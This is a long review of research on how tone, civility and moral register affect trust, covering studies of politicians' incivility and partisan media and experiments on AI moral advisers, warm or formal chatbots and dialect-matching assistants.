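In the first observational study, software scored the civility of debates in Congress from 1996 to 2015 by counting titles and words such as "perhaps" and "we". The public approved of Congress more when its debates were more civil, and according to Pacific Standard's *Are Trump's Tweets Self-Defeating?*, civility mattered about as much as crime and unemployment. But Congress contains both parties, so this result is only weak evidence about the effects of rudeness from one's own side.

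The second study compared the number of insults Trump posted on Twitter each day of his first year in office with his approval in polls. His approval among liberals and moderates was lower when he posted more insults. Frimer told Krebs in *Why Kindness Is a Winning Campaign Tactic* that the same was true of conservatives, but the passage Pacific Standard quotes from the paper says only that the insults seemed to lower conservatives' approval several days later. Trump may also have posted more insults in weeks that were already going badly for him.

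The experiments avoid that problem because participants were randomly assigned what to read. In one, some participants read three or four of Trump's rudest tweets and others read civil ones. Participants also placed themselves in one of five groups, from diehard opponents of Trump to diehard supporters. The rude tweets lowered approval in every group except the diehard supporters, whose approval didn't change. Frimer admits to Krebs that a finding of no change is hard to interpret, because the sample may have been too small to detect a change. Still, the red meat theory predicts a rise in approval among diehard supporters, and there was no sign of one.

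Another experiment used Trump's real replies to personal attacks by journalists and commentators. His approval fell when he hit back and rose when he moved on to something else. Ordinary supporters thought less of him for attacking people, and this time even his most loyal supporters preferred the civil response.

Rude remarks mostly hurt the speaker. They had little effect on the reputation of the person Trump attacked or of the speaker's party, or on who seemed to have won the exchange. They made the speaker seem less warm, but did less to change how honest or dominant he seemed, and the loss of warmth statistically explained the loss of approval. Rudeness therefore seems to hurt trust mainly by making people doubt that the speaker means well, so a supporter could like a politician less and still believe what he says.

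Feinberg, who worked with Willer on the reframing experiments, later found with Frimer that incivility also makes people less interested in what politicians have to say. Such interest is closer to perceived legitimacy than approval is. PsyPost (2023) quotes Feinberg and Frimer as unsure whether the loss of interest extends to the politician's party. A rude politician might make milder colleagues look good by comparison.

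If rudeness loses politicians support, it is odd that so many of them are rude. In *Incivility is rising among American politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) found that politicians' tweets became ruder over time, and attributed much of this to feedback. A politician who posts an insult can see how many people liked and shared it, but not how many followers disliked it. Rallies mislead politicians in the same way, because mildly disappointed supporters rarely boo.

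### Rude partisan outlets

Partisan news channels are a second source of rudeness from people on the audience's side. They are usually slanted as well as rude, so comparing their viewers with other people can't separate the effect of the rudeness from that of the slant. Druckman, Gubitz and colleagues (2017) tried to isolate the rudeness in *How Incivility on Partisan Media (De-)Polarizes the Electorate*, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2019.

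Incivility from the other party's outlet increased affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and about the other one. Incivility from their own party's outlet reduced it. Druckman and colleagues suggest that when an outlet breaks the norms of decent behaviour, people on its own side develop mixed feelings about their party. People already expect to dislike what they hear from the other side, so rudeness there only confirms their opinion.

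This result fits poorly with Frimer and Skitka, who found that a rude speaker did little harm to the party's reputation. One possible reason is that people can dismiss a politician as one badly behaved person, but see a partisan channel as representing everyone on its side. The difference matters for tone because a reader who dislikes how an ally talks might blame the ally or start to feel differently about the cause.

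To separate tone from position more fully, an experiment would need to vary how far apart the parties' politicians are on the issues independently of how rude they are to each other. Rudeness might, for example, lower people's trust in politicians, while distance on the issues might make them more hostile to the other party. A study that measured only hostility would then miss the loss of trust. The experiment would also need a version in which only the audience's own side is rude.

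### When supporters make allowances

Supporters are more forgiving of an insult from their own side when it targets an opponent. Walter and Kutlaca (2023), in *Tolerance of political intolerance*, showed Democrats and Republicans an invented Twitter exchange about the military budget, chosen because supporters of the two parties didn't disagree much about it. A politician from the participant's own party called another politician "a lunatic who should not be trusted", and the other called him a moron. The researchers varied whether the other politician belonged to the same party or the opposing one, and which of the two insulted the other first.

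Participants then rated the tweet and the politician from −100 to 100 on approval, support, willingness to vote for him and whether the tweet was justified. The table shows the average ratings in the first experiment for the 479 of 1,024 participants who remained after attention checks and other exclusions.

| What the participant's own politician did | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted an opponent first | −33 | −25 |
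| Insulted an opponent in reply | −4 | −9 |
| Insulted a party colleague first | −67 | −54 |
| Insulted a party colleague in reply | −41 | −20 |

Participants rated attacks on opponents much less harshly than attacks on colleagues, and replies less harshly than unprovoked insults. In a second experiment, with 296 participants and only unprovoked insults, the average rating was −24 for attacks on opponents and −39 for attacks on colleagues.

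These results qualify the finding about Trump's supporters more than they contradict it. Every average is below zero, even for a politician who was only answering an insult from the other party. The experiments also had no polite version of the tweet, so they compare targets and can't measure how much the rudeness itself reduced support.

The comparison between targets is also flawed. Politicians from different parties each defended their own party's goals, while politicians from the same party argued about whether to compromise with the other party. Some participants may have disagreed with their own politician about whether to compromise, and marked him down for his position as well as his manners.

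Walter and Kutlaca think supporters excuse attacks on opponents as a sign of loyalty. In the first experiment, participants rated loyalty a more likely motive when the target was an opponent (0.8, compared with 0.2 otherwise, on a scale from −3 to 3). But they thought it even more likely that the attacker wanted to hurt the opponent, at about 1.3. So they could recognize the malice and still partly excuse the attack.

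The attention checks showed that many people mistook party colleagues for opponents, which the researchers hadn't set out to study. In the first experiment, about 42% of those who read an exchange between two politicians from the same party said they came from different parties. Only about 4% of those who read about politicians from different parties made the reverse mistake. In the second experiment, the instructions reminded everyone who was arguing with whom, but about a third of those who read about colleagues still got it wrong. Including these people in the analysis didn't change the main results.

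Walter and Kutlaca suspect that people were protecting their party's image by overlooking a fight inside it. A simpler explanation may be that most insults Americans hear from politicians cross party lines. Either way, many people took rudeness as evidence of disagreement between parties, even with party symbols beside the tweets. People who get a curt answer from a chatbot could likewise assume that it disagrees with them when it doesn't.

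### What counts as rude

Even people on the same side disagree about which remarks are offensive. In Walter and Kutlaca's first experiment, Republicans rated the tweets as less uncivil than Democrats did, but there was no such difference in the second.

The second experiment measured how much participants cared about the moral values of loyalty, authority and purity, taken together. Republicans who cared more about these values were more approving of a politician who insulted an opponent, while Democrats who cared more were less approving, perhaps because they worried about their party's image. The groups were small, and the researchers call the pattern preliminary. If it holds, a writer can't judge whether to be fierce on a reader's behalf just from knowing that the reader values loyalty.

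Vargiu, Nai and Garzia go further in *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2026), arguing that rudeness is entirely a matter of perception. In February 2024 they showed 1,884 Americans profiles of invented candidates, each of whom insulted or ridiculed an opponent. The profiles varied at random in features such as the candidate's gender and personality, whether the attack was a reply, and how common such attacks were in that campaign.

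People thought an attack was more uncivil when the candidate had an aggressive personality and when incivility was widespread in the campaign. The researchers had expected people to mind an insult less in those cases. People with authoritarian or populist views, and those who felt marginalized, saw less incivility in the attacks. Whether people punished a candidate depended partly on how uncivil they thought the attack was.

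A reader's impression of a text depends on who they think wrote it, and a reputation can make the same words sound worse. So a researcher studying a tone mismatch has to ask the people whose trust is at issue how the text sounded to them, rather than rely on software or a panel of other readers to decide that it is preachy or cold.

### What carries over to AI

People care about a speaker's manner even when they are on the same side, and this is the finding most likely to apply to chatbots. Trump's supporters still preferred him to be civil, and they judged his warmth separately from his honesty. Someone who agrees with a chatbot could likewise find it cold without doubting its facts.

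People are less likely to excuse rudeness from an AI that shares their position than from a human ally. Suppose a nurse is campaigning against the closure of her ward, and a local politician from her party calls the head of the council a moron. She may wince, but she can also take the insult as a sign that he will fight for the ward even when doing so hurts him. If a chatbot uses the same word in a letter it drafts for her, she can't infer anything about its character, because it has no party loyalty and no record of fighting for anyone. She may also worry about how the letter will make her look.

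People also adjust their standards to the speaker's role. *Americans hold their political leaders to a higher discursive standard* (2020), another paper by Frimer and Skitka, finds that people expect more politeness from leaders than from ordinary members of the same party. A chatbot has neither role, and its users may judge it as they would a doctor or a librarian, who can be reserved without offending anyone but can't sneer.

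The biggest difference is the offence itself. Users more often complain that assistants are bland or preachy than that they insult people. In most of these experiments the audience watched a politician insult somebody else, whereas a chatbot's lecture is addressed to the reader. Participants in Walter and Kutlaca's experiments minded insults more when the target was on their own side, so readers might mind a lecture a lot. But a lecture is much milder than "moron", and a bland answer has no target. The size of the effects on politicians' approval is therefore no guide to how much a lecture would lower users' approval of a chatbot.

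Rudeness may affect concentration as well as approval. Frimer tells Krebs about a study in which paediatricians took worse care of infants after colleagues had been rude to them. The doctors clearly weren't retaliating against the infants, so Frimer thinks they kept thinking about the rudeness and lost concentration. If a chatbot's manner has even a weak version of this effect, someone who agrees with its advice but resents its tone could overlook a mistake in the dose.

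## Experiments with AI moral advisers

People judge speakers' character by their moral reasoning as well as their manners. Psychologists have mostly studied this with sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to kill one person to save several. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) found that people trust someone who would push a stranger to his death to save five people less than someone who would refuse. Myers and Everett (2025) summarise the results in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. Participants read two answers, one saying that five lives are worth more than one and the other saying that killing is simply wrong. They rated the speaker who said killing is wrong as more trustworthy, and trusted that speaker more in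 a game where one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back. Later studies by other teams had similar results, and the preference remains when researchers account for participants' own judgments.

The usual explanation is that people treat moral reasoning as evidence of how someone will behave towards them. A person who would kill a stranger for a better overall outcome might also abandon a friend for one. In the 2016 studies, people distrusted the utilitarian speaker less if he said the decision had been very hard, perhaps because this suggested that he still cared about the person he would sacrifice. Saying the decision was hard doesn't change the verdict or the principle behind it, so this result is closer to an effect of tone than most findings on moral advice.

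The speaker's role matters too. Myers and Everett describe a study of about 23,000 people in 22 countries on trust in political leaders during the COVID-19 pandemic. People had less trust in leaders who accepted harming some citizens for the greater good, but more in leaders who wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would help most. Both views are utilitarian. People may want a leader to be impartial but not a friend, and it isn't obvious whether a chatbot is more like a leader or a friend.

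### Comparing human and AI advisers

Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in Britain. The first, with 1,008 people, tested whether distrust of utilitarian advice extends to AI. Each person read about either human advisers or "artificial moral advisors", and gave their own view of a dilemma before seeing any advice. In some dilemmas, a death was the means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding. In others, the death was a side effect, such as diverting poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one.

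The adviser then either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong. Participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. They next saw a second adviser of the same kind, human or AI, give the opposite type of advice on the other type of dilemma.

The second study, with 1,030 people, replaced the side-effect dilemmas with choices between helping strangers and helping someone close. In one, an engineer called Janet has planned to spend a week building houses as a volunteer, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. The utilitarian adviser told Janet to volunteer because that would make more people happy, and the other adviser told her that she had a special duty to her mother.

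In both studies, people trusted the AI less than the human when the two gave identical advice. They were also less willing to rely on it in future and blamed others more for following it. The table shows how much more people trusted three kinds of adviser than an AI that gave utilitarian advice, in standard deviations and at the same average level of agreement. The figures are sums of the paper's regression coefficients, assuming each coefficient measures a difference from the utilitarian AI.

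| Dilemma | AI, duty-based advice | Human, utilitarian advice | Human, duty-based advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing one person as a means (first study) | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.37 |
| Killing one person as a side effect (first study) | +0.09 | +0.32 | +0.57 |
| Killing one person as a means (second study) | +0.11 | +0.26 | +0.60 |
| Helping strangers instead of someone close (second study) | −0.03 | +0.29 | +0.33 |

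The AI label mattered more than the reasoning. In the second study's killing dilemmas, trust in the most and least trusted advisers differed by 0.60 standard deviations. The label accounts for 0.26 to 0.49 standard deviations of that gap and the reasoning for 0.11 to 0.34, depending on which kind of advice we hold constant. On average, the label accounts for about 60% of the gap. In Janet's dilemma and the similar one about charity, it accounts for nearly all of it.

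Utilitarian reasoning reduced trust in the AI less than it reduced trust in the human, perhaps because people expected it from a machine. In the second study, participants were more surprised when an AI gave duty-based advice. Everett told the University of Kent, in *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, that trust depends on whether people feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses. That may be true, but in these experiments changing an AI's reasoning changed trust in it by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation.

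Agreement with the advice mattered more than either. People whose own view was one standard deviation closer to the advice trusted a utilitarian AI about half a standard deviation more. Agreement also narrowed the gap in trust between utilitarian and duty-based AIs. The coefficients imply almost no gap among people who agreed with the advice clearly more than average. Most of the distrust of utilitarian advice came from people who disagreed with it.

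Most people who agreed with a utilitarian verdict had probably reached it by utilitarian reasoning, so the AI's moral register suited them too. The finding is therefore not quite evidence that people forgive the wrong moral register in an AI that agrees with them.

### Agreement with an AI as a fluke

Myers and Everett also asked whether participants expected to agree with the adviser on a different kind of moral problem. People who had agreed more with a human adviser expected more agreement next time, while those who had agreed more with an AI adviser expected less. This difference between human and AI advisers was small in the first study (a standardised effect of 0.10, p = 0.031) and clearer in the second (0.19, p < 0.001). People who expected to keep agreeing with an adviser trusted it more.

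So someone who thinks Janet should stay with her mother may still see it as luck when an AI agrees. If this result applies to real chatbots, a chatbot that agrees with a user on one question does little to convince them that it shares their values. But these AI advisers were imaginary, and each gave only one piece of advice. A user who has agreed with a chatbot 50 times has better evidence about how it will answer the next question.

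In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, some participants agreed with an AI adviser but gave it no credit. Those who followed its advice explained the choice with their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths are better. One participant wrote that the program "only sees the end goal". These participants resemble people who share an AI's position but dislike its tone, although they might have distrusted a machine whatever reasons it gave.

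The last two studies by Myers and Everett, with 189 and 377 people, tested which kind of adviser people take for an AI. Participants saw how several unlabelled advisers answered three versions of a dilemma. In the larger study, James must kill a random colleague to stop a bomb from killing the other five. The other versions replace James with Julie or have the bomb threaten about 1,000 people. Participants most trusted the adviser that always advised against killing, and least trusted the one that changed its answer only when James became Julie. When asked to pick out the AI, 48.5% chose the adviser that always recommended killing. A chatbot that reasons from the number of lives saved may therefore remind people that they are dealing with a machine.

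### Following advice without trusting the adviser

Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person, even when the algorithm performs as well or better. In the classic experiments, people who saw a statistical model and a human forecaster make the same mistake lost confidence in the model faster than in the human. People seem to object to algorithms on moral questions partly because they think a machine has no inner experience.

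Algorithm aversion lowers people's trust in AI advice but usually doesn't make them ignore it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), by Claessens, Bocian and colleagues, covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, especially when the advice was utilitarian, but they still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice, and more so when it was duty-based.

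In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday problems instead of life-and-death ones. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote both selfish and altruistic advice. The researchers told some of the 189 participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, an invented person with a PhD in philosophy.

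People who read the selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read the altruistic advice. The label did not significantly change this effect. But participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

A second experiment lowered trust much further. The 490 participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless answers. For example, it advised one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. All the participants then read the same sensible advice about either the laptop or a used car.

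The people who had seen AdviceAI give useless answers trusted it far less but followed its advice just as much. Compared with participants' earlier answers, the selfish and altruistic advice moved people about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been helpful and about 29 points apart when it had been useless, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to judge each piece of advice separately and follow it if nothing looks wrong.

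In four studies for a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff also found that AI and human moral advice were about equally persuasive. In the last study, participants made a choice before reading any advice. Many switched when the advice opposed their choice, and they were more likely to switch if they found the advice helpful.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred AI advice to human advice, but that neither kind changed their behaviour when real rewards depended on it. Most of the other experiments measured opinions about imaginary people, which participants could revise without losing anything. Those results may therefore overstate how far people would follow an AI when they had something to lose.

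A chatbot that loses a user's trust because of its tone may still keep much of its influence. A company that measured only trust would overestimate how cautiously such users treat its advice.

### Why labelled and blind comparisons disagree

Myers and Everett's results suggest that people don't want moral advice from AI, but an experiment with the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist" seems to show the opposite. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers with those of the column's writer, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the researchers used 20 published letters and gave GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing so that the styles would be similar.

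Participants didn't know who or what had written each answer. They were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 18 experts, including four pastors and a rabbi. Their ratings of usefulness didn't differ significantly between Appiah and GPT-4. When they had to choose, 57% of all participants preferred the AI's advice, as did 59.6% of those recruited online.

A second experiment with 642 people shows how much depends on the design. The researchers divided participants into three groups:

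- The first group read only the dilemma and said whether they would rather have advice from a human or a computer. In this group, 72% did not prefer the AI.
- The second group read both answers and knew which was which, and 53% did not prefer the AI's.
- The third group read both answers without labels, and 46% did not prefer the AI's.

Reading the advice reduced aversion by 19 percentage points, and removing the labels reduced it by another seven. With about 214 people in each group, the seven-point difference could be due to chance unless each person made several choices. So people who are asked in a survey whether they want moral advice from AI will show strong aversion, while people who judge the advice blind will show little or none, even if both groups come from the same population.

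Participants in the two kinds of study also answered different questions. Myers and Everett asked how trustworthy an adviser was, which invites people to think about machines in general. Meincke and colleagues asked which of two texts was more useful. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that the wording of the question can matter even when everyone knows the source. People who had followed the advice rated ChatGPT as a lower moral authority than an unnamed "moral advisor", but rated identical advice as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT.

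Readers may guess the source even in a blind test. In *A moral Turing test*, which appears on Google DeepMind's website, people read justifications for moral choices, guessed whether a human or a model had written each one, and said whether they agreed. They guessed correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They were less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed it came from an AI, whether or not it did.

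Words that suggest weighing costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", affected both participants' guesses about whether an AI had made a judgment and their agreement with it. It is unclear whether people disliked a judgment because they thought an AI had made it, or disliked it first and then attributed it to an AI. Either way, moral register can have an effect partly by making a text sound machine-made.

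Experiments that label advice as coming from an AI are closer to ordinary use, because people who consult a chatbot know what it is. But most of these people also see its answer, so surveys about AI advice in the abstract probably exaggerate their reluctance. The blind comparison is more informative about people who read AI-written advice without knowing it, for example in a letter a colleague drafted with a chatbot.

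The ethicist study is also limited as evidence about tone because the researchers had GPT-4 imitate Appiah's style, which removed some of the difference in tone that readers would otherwise have noticed. An answer in GPT-4's usual style might have done better or worse.

### Adopting a model's moral reasoning

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines what happens when people talk repeatedly with an AI that reasons differently from them. Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from duties and one from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models, for about two and a half exchanges per dilemma on average, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

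The duty-based model strengthened people's deontological inclination and left their utilitarian inclination unchanged, while the utilitarian model did the reverse. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, and two weeks later by 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the principles rather than just complied. They also report that, in a second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's views of social and political policies.

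The first study can't establish that people adopted the reasoning, because its measure uses only their verdicts. The method, called process dissociation, mixes two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, duty forbids the harm but the consequences favour it. In the other, both forbid it. The standard calculation is:

*U* = (share of harms rejected when both forbid them) − (share rejected when the two conflict)

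*D* = (share rejected when the two conflict) / (1 − *U*)

*U* is the utilitarian inclination and *D* the deontological one. For example, a man might reject the harm in 90% of the dilemmas where both principles forbid it and in 60% of those where they conflict. His *U* is 0.3 and his *D* is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. After he talks with the utilitarian model, the first rate stays at 90% but the second falls to 40%. His *U* rises to 0.5, while his *D* falls only slightly, to 0.8. He would appear to have become selectively more utilitarian even if he had copied the model's verdicts without considering its reasons.

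The follow-up has a related problem. People judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered their last answer. The policy results are better evidence of a more general change, since those questions were different.

The dilemmas where both principles forbid the harm would be useful for studying tone mismatch, because the two models should have given the same verdict for different reasons. Comparing people's reactions to these dilemmas alone would come close to isolating the effect of moral register, but the main results combine them with the other kind.

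### The same verdict with different justifications

In most of these experiments, the verdict changes along with the reasoning. Controlling statistically for agreement helps, but it can't show how one person would react to the same verdict justified in two different ways.

Two of the studies hold the verdict fixed. Krügel and colleagues showed people an answer to the footbridge dilemma that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, when it would still take either side, and then asked them about the dilemma. They varied whether the answer included its argument or only the recommendation, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table shows the percentage of people who thought it right to push the stranger.

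| Source and form of the advice | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a large difference, but the researchers could not detect any effect of the argument. When the advice came with an argument, the results closely matched those of the team's 2023 experiment, in which 63% of participants thought it right to push if ChatGPT advised it and 25% if ChatGPT advised against it. Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any recommendation that relieves them of a painful choice.

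The effect may look larger than it was because the analysis included only the 1,269 people who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. People who had forgotten the advice were probably less influenced by it. The experiment also lacked a group that received no advice.

In their third experiment, with 663 people, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons AdviceAI gave. It always recommended the selfish option, but with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The version without reasons repeated the facts of the case so that the texts were about equally long. One absurd reason was that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for $200.

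Answers became about eight points more selfish on the 100-point scale among people who read good reasons or none, with no significant difference between the two groups. People who read absurd reasons moved about seven points in the opposite direction, toward altruism. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal, so it needs replication.

When the verdict stays the same, better reasons can raise trust in an AI adviser without making people more likely to follow its advice. Participants rated AdviceAI most trustworthy when it gave good reasons, less so when it gave none, and least when its reasons were absurd. In the study by Krügel and colleagues, people who followed ChatGPT's advice also found it more plausible with an argument (4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.49).

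Neither study compared two sound justifications for the same verdict in different moral registers. An AI could tell the man with the laptop to honour the sale because a promise is binding, or because his uncle's goodwill is worth more than $100. The altruistic advice in the experiments by Landes and colleagues mixed the two registers, praising integrity and promising fulfilment in the same paragraph. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports that Zhang and Zhao varied a chatbot's conversational style as well as its verdict. However, the chatbot's moral reasoning still changed with the verdict.

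Asking users whether an AI's reasons mattered to them wouldn't settle whether those reasons changed their answers. In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, people who had read good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but their answers had not moved detectably further than those of people who had read no reasons.

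## Experiments that give the same AI advice in different tones

Some experiments isolate tone better by keeping an AI's recommendation or argument the same and changing only the wording. Several also measure what people do with the advice, so they can show whether tone affects deference as well as trust.

### Warm and neutral advice

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth using questions with right answers. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, along with a chatbot's answer to each. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito.

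One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers after a chatbot rewrote them to begin with "Amazing question!", include emojis and end with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy and could check the answers with a search engine or another chatbot.

People agreed with the wrong answers more often when the answers were warm. The answers were equally wrong in both groups, so this effect is separate from the extra errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained to be warm. A warm chatbot could therefore make more mistakes, and people could be more likely to accept them.

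A second experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), found no such effect on decisions. In it, 407 people in Britain read about an invented city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then talked with an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but its tone was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. For half of the participants, it also explained the arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

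Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, whether the assistant was warm or neutral. With about 145 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to roughly 11 percentage points in either direction.

The results for confidence in the experts are harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by 11.5 points after a conversation with the neutral assistant that didn't mention people's backgrounds. It fell by only about 4 points if the assistant was warm or used personal analogies, and by 8.2 points if both were true. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's hobbies suit a warm assistant but sound odd from a neutral one. They may be right, but the pattern comes from one experiment, and warmth made no significant difference on average across the versions with and without analogies.

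Most participants initially disagreed with the assistant, but 116 had already rejected the budget and so agreed with it. Of these, 60 of the 65 who talked with the neutral assistant still rejected the budget afterwards, as did 45 of the 51 who talked with the warm one. The groups are small, but the warm assistant's praise and emojis didn't lead many people who already agreed with it to change their minds.

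Yazan and colleagues think warmth matters mainly when people are unsure. They also think that, because the city was imaginary, participants may not have worried about being wrong. The two experiments also used different tasks. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a factual question has little to go on except the chatbot's reply, whereas people considering the flood budget could weigh arguments from both sides.

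### Formal, humorous and romantic explanations

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, compared more tones on three kinds of decision:

- 292 people rated how much they wanted to watch invented films, for which an AI had written advertisements.
- 338 people gave their opinions on issues such as school uniforms, for which an AI had written an argument in favour.
- 215 people estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend, with the help of an AI's risk score and its reasons.

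Everyone did the same task three times, first with no AI text, then with neutral AI text, and then with the same content in a randomly chosen tone. That tone could be formal, authoritative, humorous, or neutral again. It could also be romantic for the films, or casual for the other two tasks.

Only opinions on the issues shifted overall. People who read the humorous arguments moved away from the AI's position, compared with people who read neutral, formal or authoritative ones. Okoso and colleagues suspect the jokes made the arguments less credible. They also report that participants tended to support the AI's positions and that the neutral arguments strengthened this support. This is some evidence that the wrong tone can weaken agreement, although the averages include people who disagreed from the start.

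The humorous arguments may also have been weaker. In the neutral version of one text, cancelling student debt lets graduates contribute more to the economy, while in the humorous version the economy "might actually start to look like it's had its morning coffee". The second claim is vaguer and less certain, so it might persuade fewer people even without the joke.

Jokes about the defendants had no detectable effect on the risk estimates. One text described a 51-year-old with a drink-driving charge as "more into knitting than committing crimes". Some participants found such informality inappropriate for a serious subject, but they could still see and use the AI's score and the defendant's record.

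In the film task, older people wanted to watch the films more after formal advertisements (a correlation of 0.31 with age) and less after romantic ones (−0.31). Men tended to respond better than women to the romantic tone, though this difference was not significant on its own. Okoso and colleagues conclude that tone influences older people more, but they found no significant correlation with age in the other two tasks. They also cite a study of voice assistants in which older people preferred casual to formal speech, so a company can't choose a level of formality from a user's age alone.

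People also reacted to the same tone in opposite ways. One participant gave films higher scores because the romantic language was richer, while another found it overdone and lost interest. An authoritative argument sounded knowledgeable to one reader and arrogant to another. If such reactions cancel out, an experiment can find no average effect even though the tone changed many people's decisions.

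### Tone when the stakes are high

The best tone may also depend on how much is at stake. Zhang and Zhao tested this with 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and well educated. Each person first talked about stress for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm, with expressions of care and emojis, or formal and efficient. The chatbot then gave a prewritten answer to a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person to help more people or refusing to cause harm. Lives were at stake in only some of the dilemmas.

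The chatbot's style alone had little influence on whether people saw it as capable of moral choices or moral concern, according to PsyPost. People tended to trust the warm chatbot more when the stakes were low. In life-or-death dilemmas, they saw the formal one as more capable of moral choices and concern, particularly when it recommended the sacrifice.

The chatbot seemed slightly more caring when it accepted the sacrifice. Zhang thinks people may have seen its acceptance as concern for saving lives. The result is surprising because people usually distrust utilitarian advisers, although seeming to care is not the same as being trustworthy.

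These results are suggestive at best. The experiment tested eight combinations of style, verdict and stakes, with only about 56 people in each, and PsyPost's account doesn't include effect sizes. The experiment measured people's impressions of the chatbot, not whether they took its advice.

In a University of Washington thesis by Su, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, 227 American participants read a conversation between a chatbot and a woman called Anna about either a security alert or wearing masks on the bus. In the mask scenario, Anna already wears one carefully and the chatbot advises wearing one in crowded places, so the two agree. In the high-risk version, she is in her seventies and has heard that another outbreak is coming. In the low-risk version, she is a student and the outbreak is fading.

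The precise chatbot gave a numbered list of steps. The supportive one gave much the same steps but also acknowledged Anna's feelings, asked what worried her most and offered more help. Participants rated their emotional trust (the sense that the chatbot would listen and care) and cognitive trust (confidence in its competence and reliability). They also rated how likely they would be to follow the advice if they were in Anna's place.

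The supportive style raised emotional trust by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. It lowered cognitive trust by 0.26 points, though this was not quite statistically significant. Cognitive trust predicted willingness to follow the advice at both levels of risk, but emotional trust did so only at low risk. This partly agrees with Zhang and Zhao's finding that warmth matters less when the stakes are high, but the level of risk didn't significantly change how the two styles affected either kind of trust.

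Su doesn't report whether style changed people's overall willingness to follow the advice. Multiplying the thesis's coefficients suggests that the supportive style lowered willingness by about 0.13 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, through its effects on trust. So people may feel better cared for by a supportive chatbot but be very slightly less inclined to follow its advice. Length could also explain this, because in the security scenario the supportive answer was about four times as long and asked questions before giving any advice.

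### Assistants that sound like the user

A company might try to avoid a tone mismatch by having its assistant copy the way each user speaks. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who use queer slang. Participants watched short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could use an assistant's suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

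Every participant used two assistants, one that wrote in standard American English and one that wrote in the participant's own dialect or slang. GPT-4 had written the phrases in advance, and the researchers kept only those that at least four of five reviewers recognised as the right dialect or slang.

The speakers of African American English relied slightly more on the assistant that used standard English. They also trusted it more and found it more satisfying and less frustrating. The difference in reliance was not significant among the people who use queer slang, although the paper's abstract suggests that they also relied more on the standard English assistant. They found the slang more frustrating but felt more connected to the assistant that used it.

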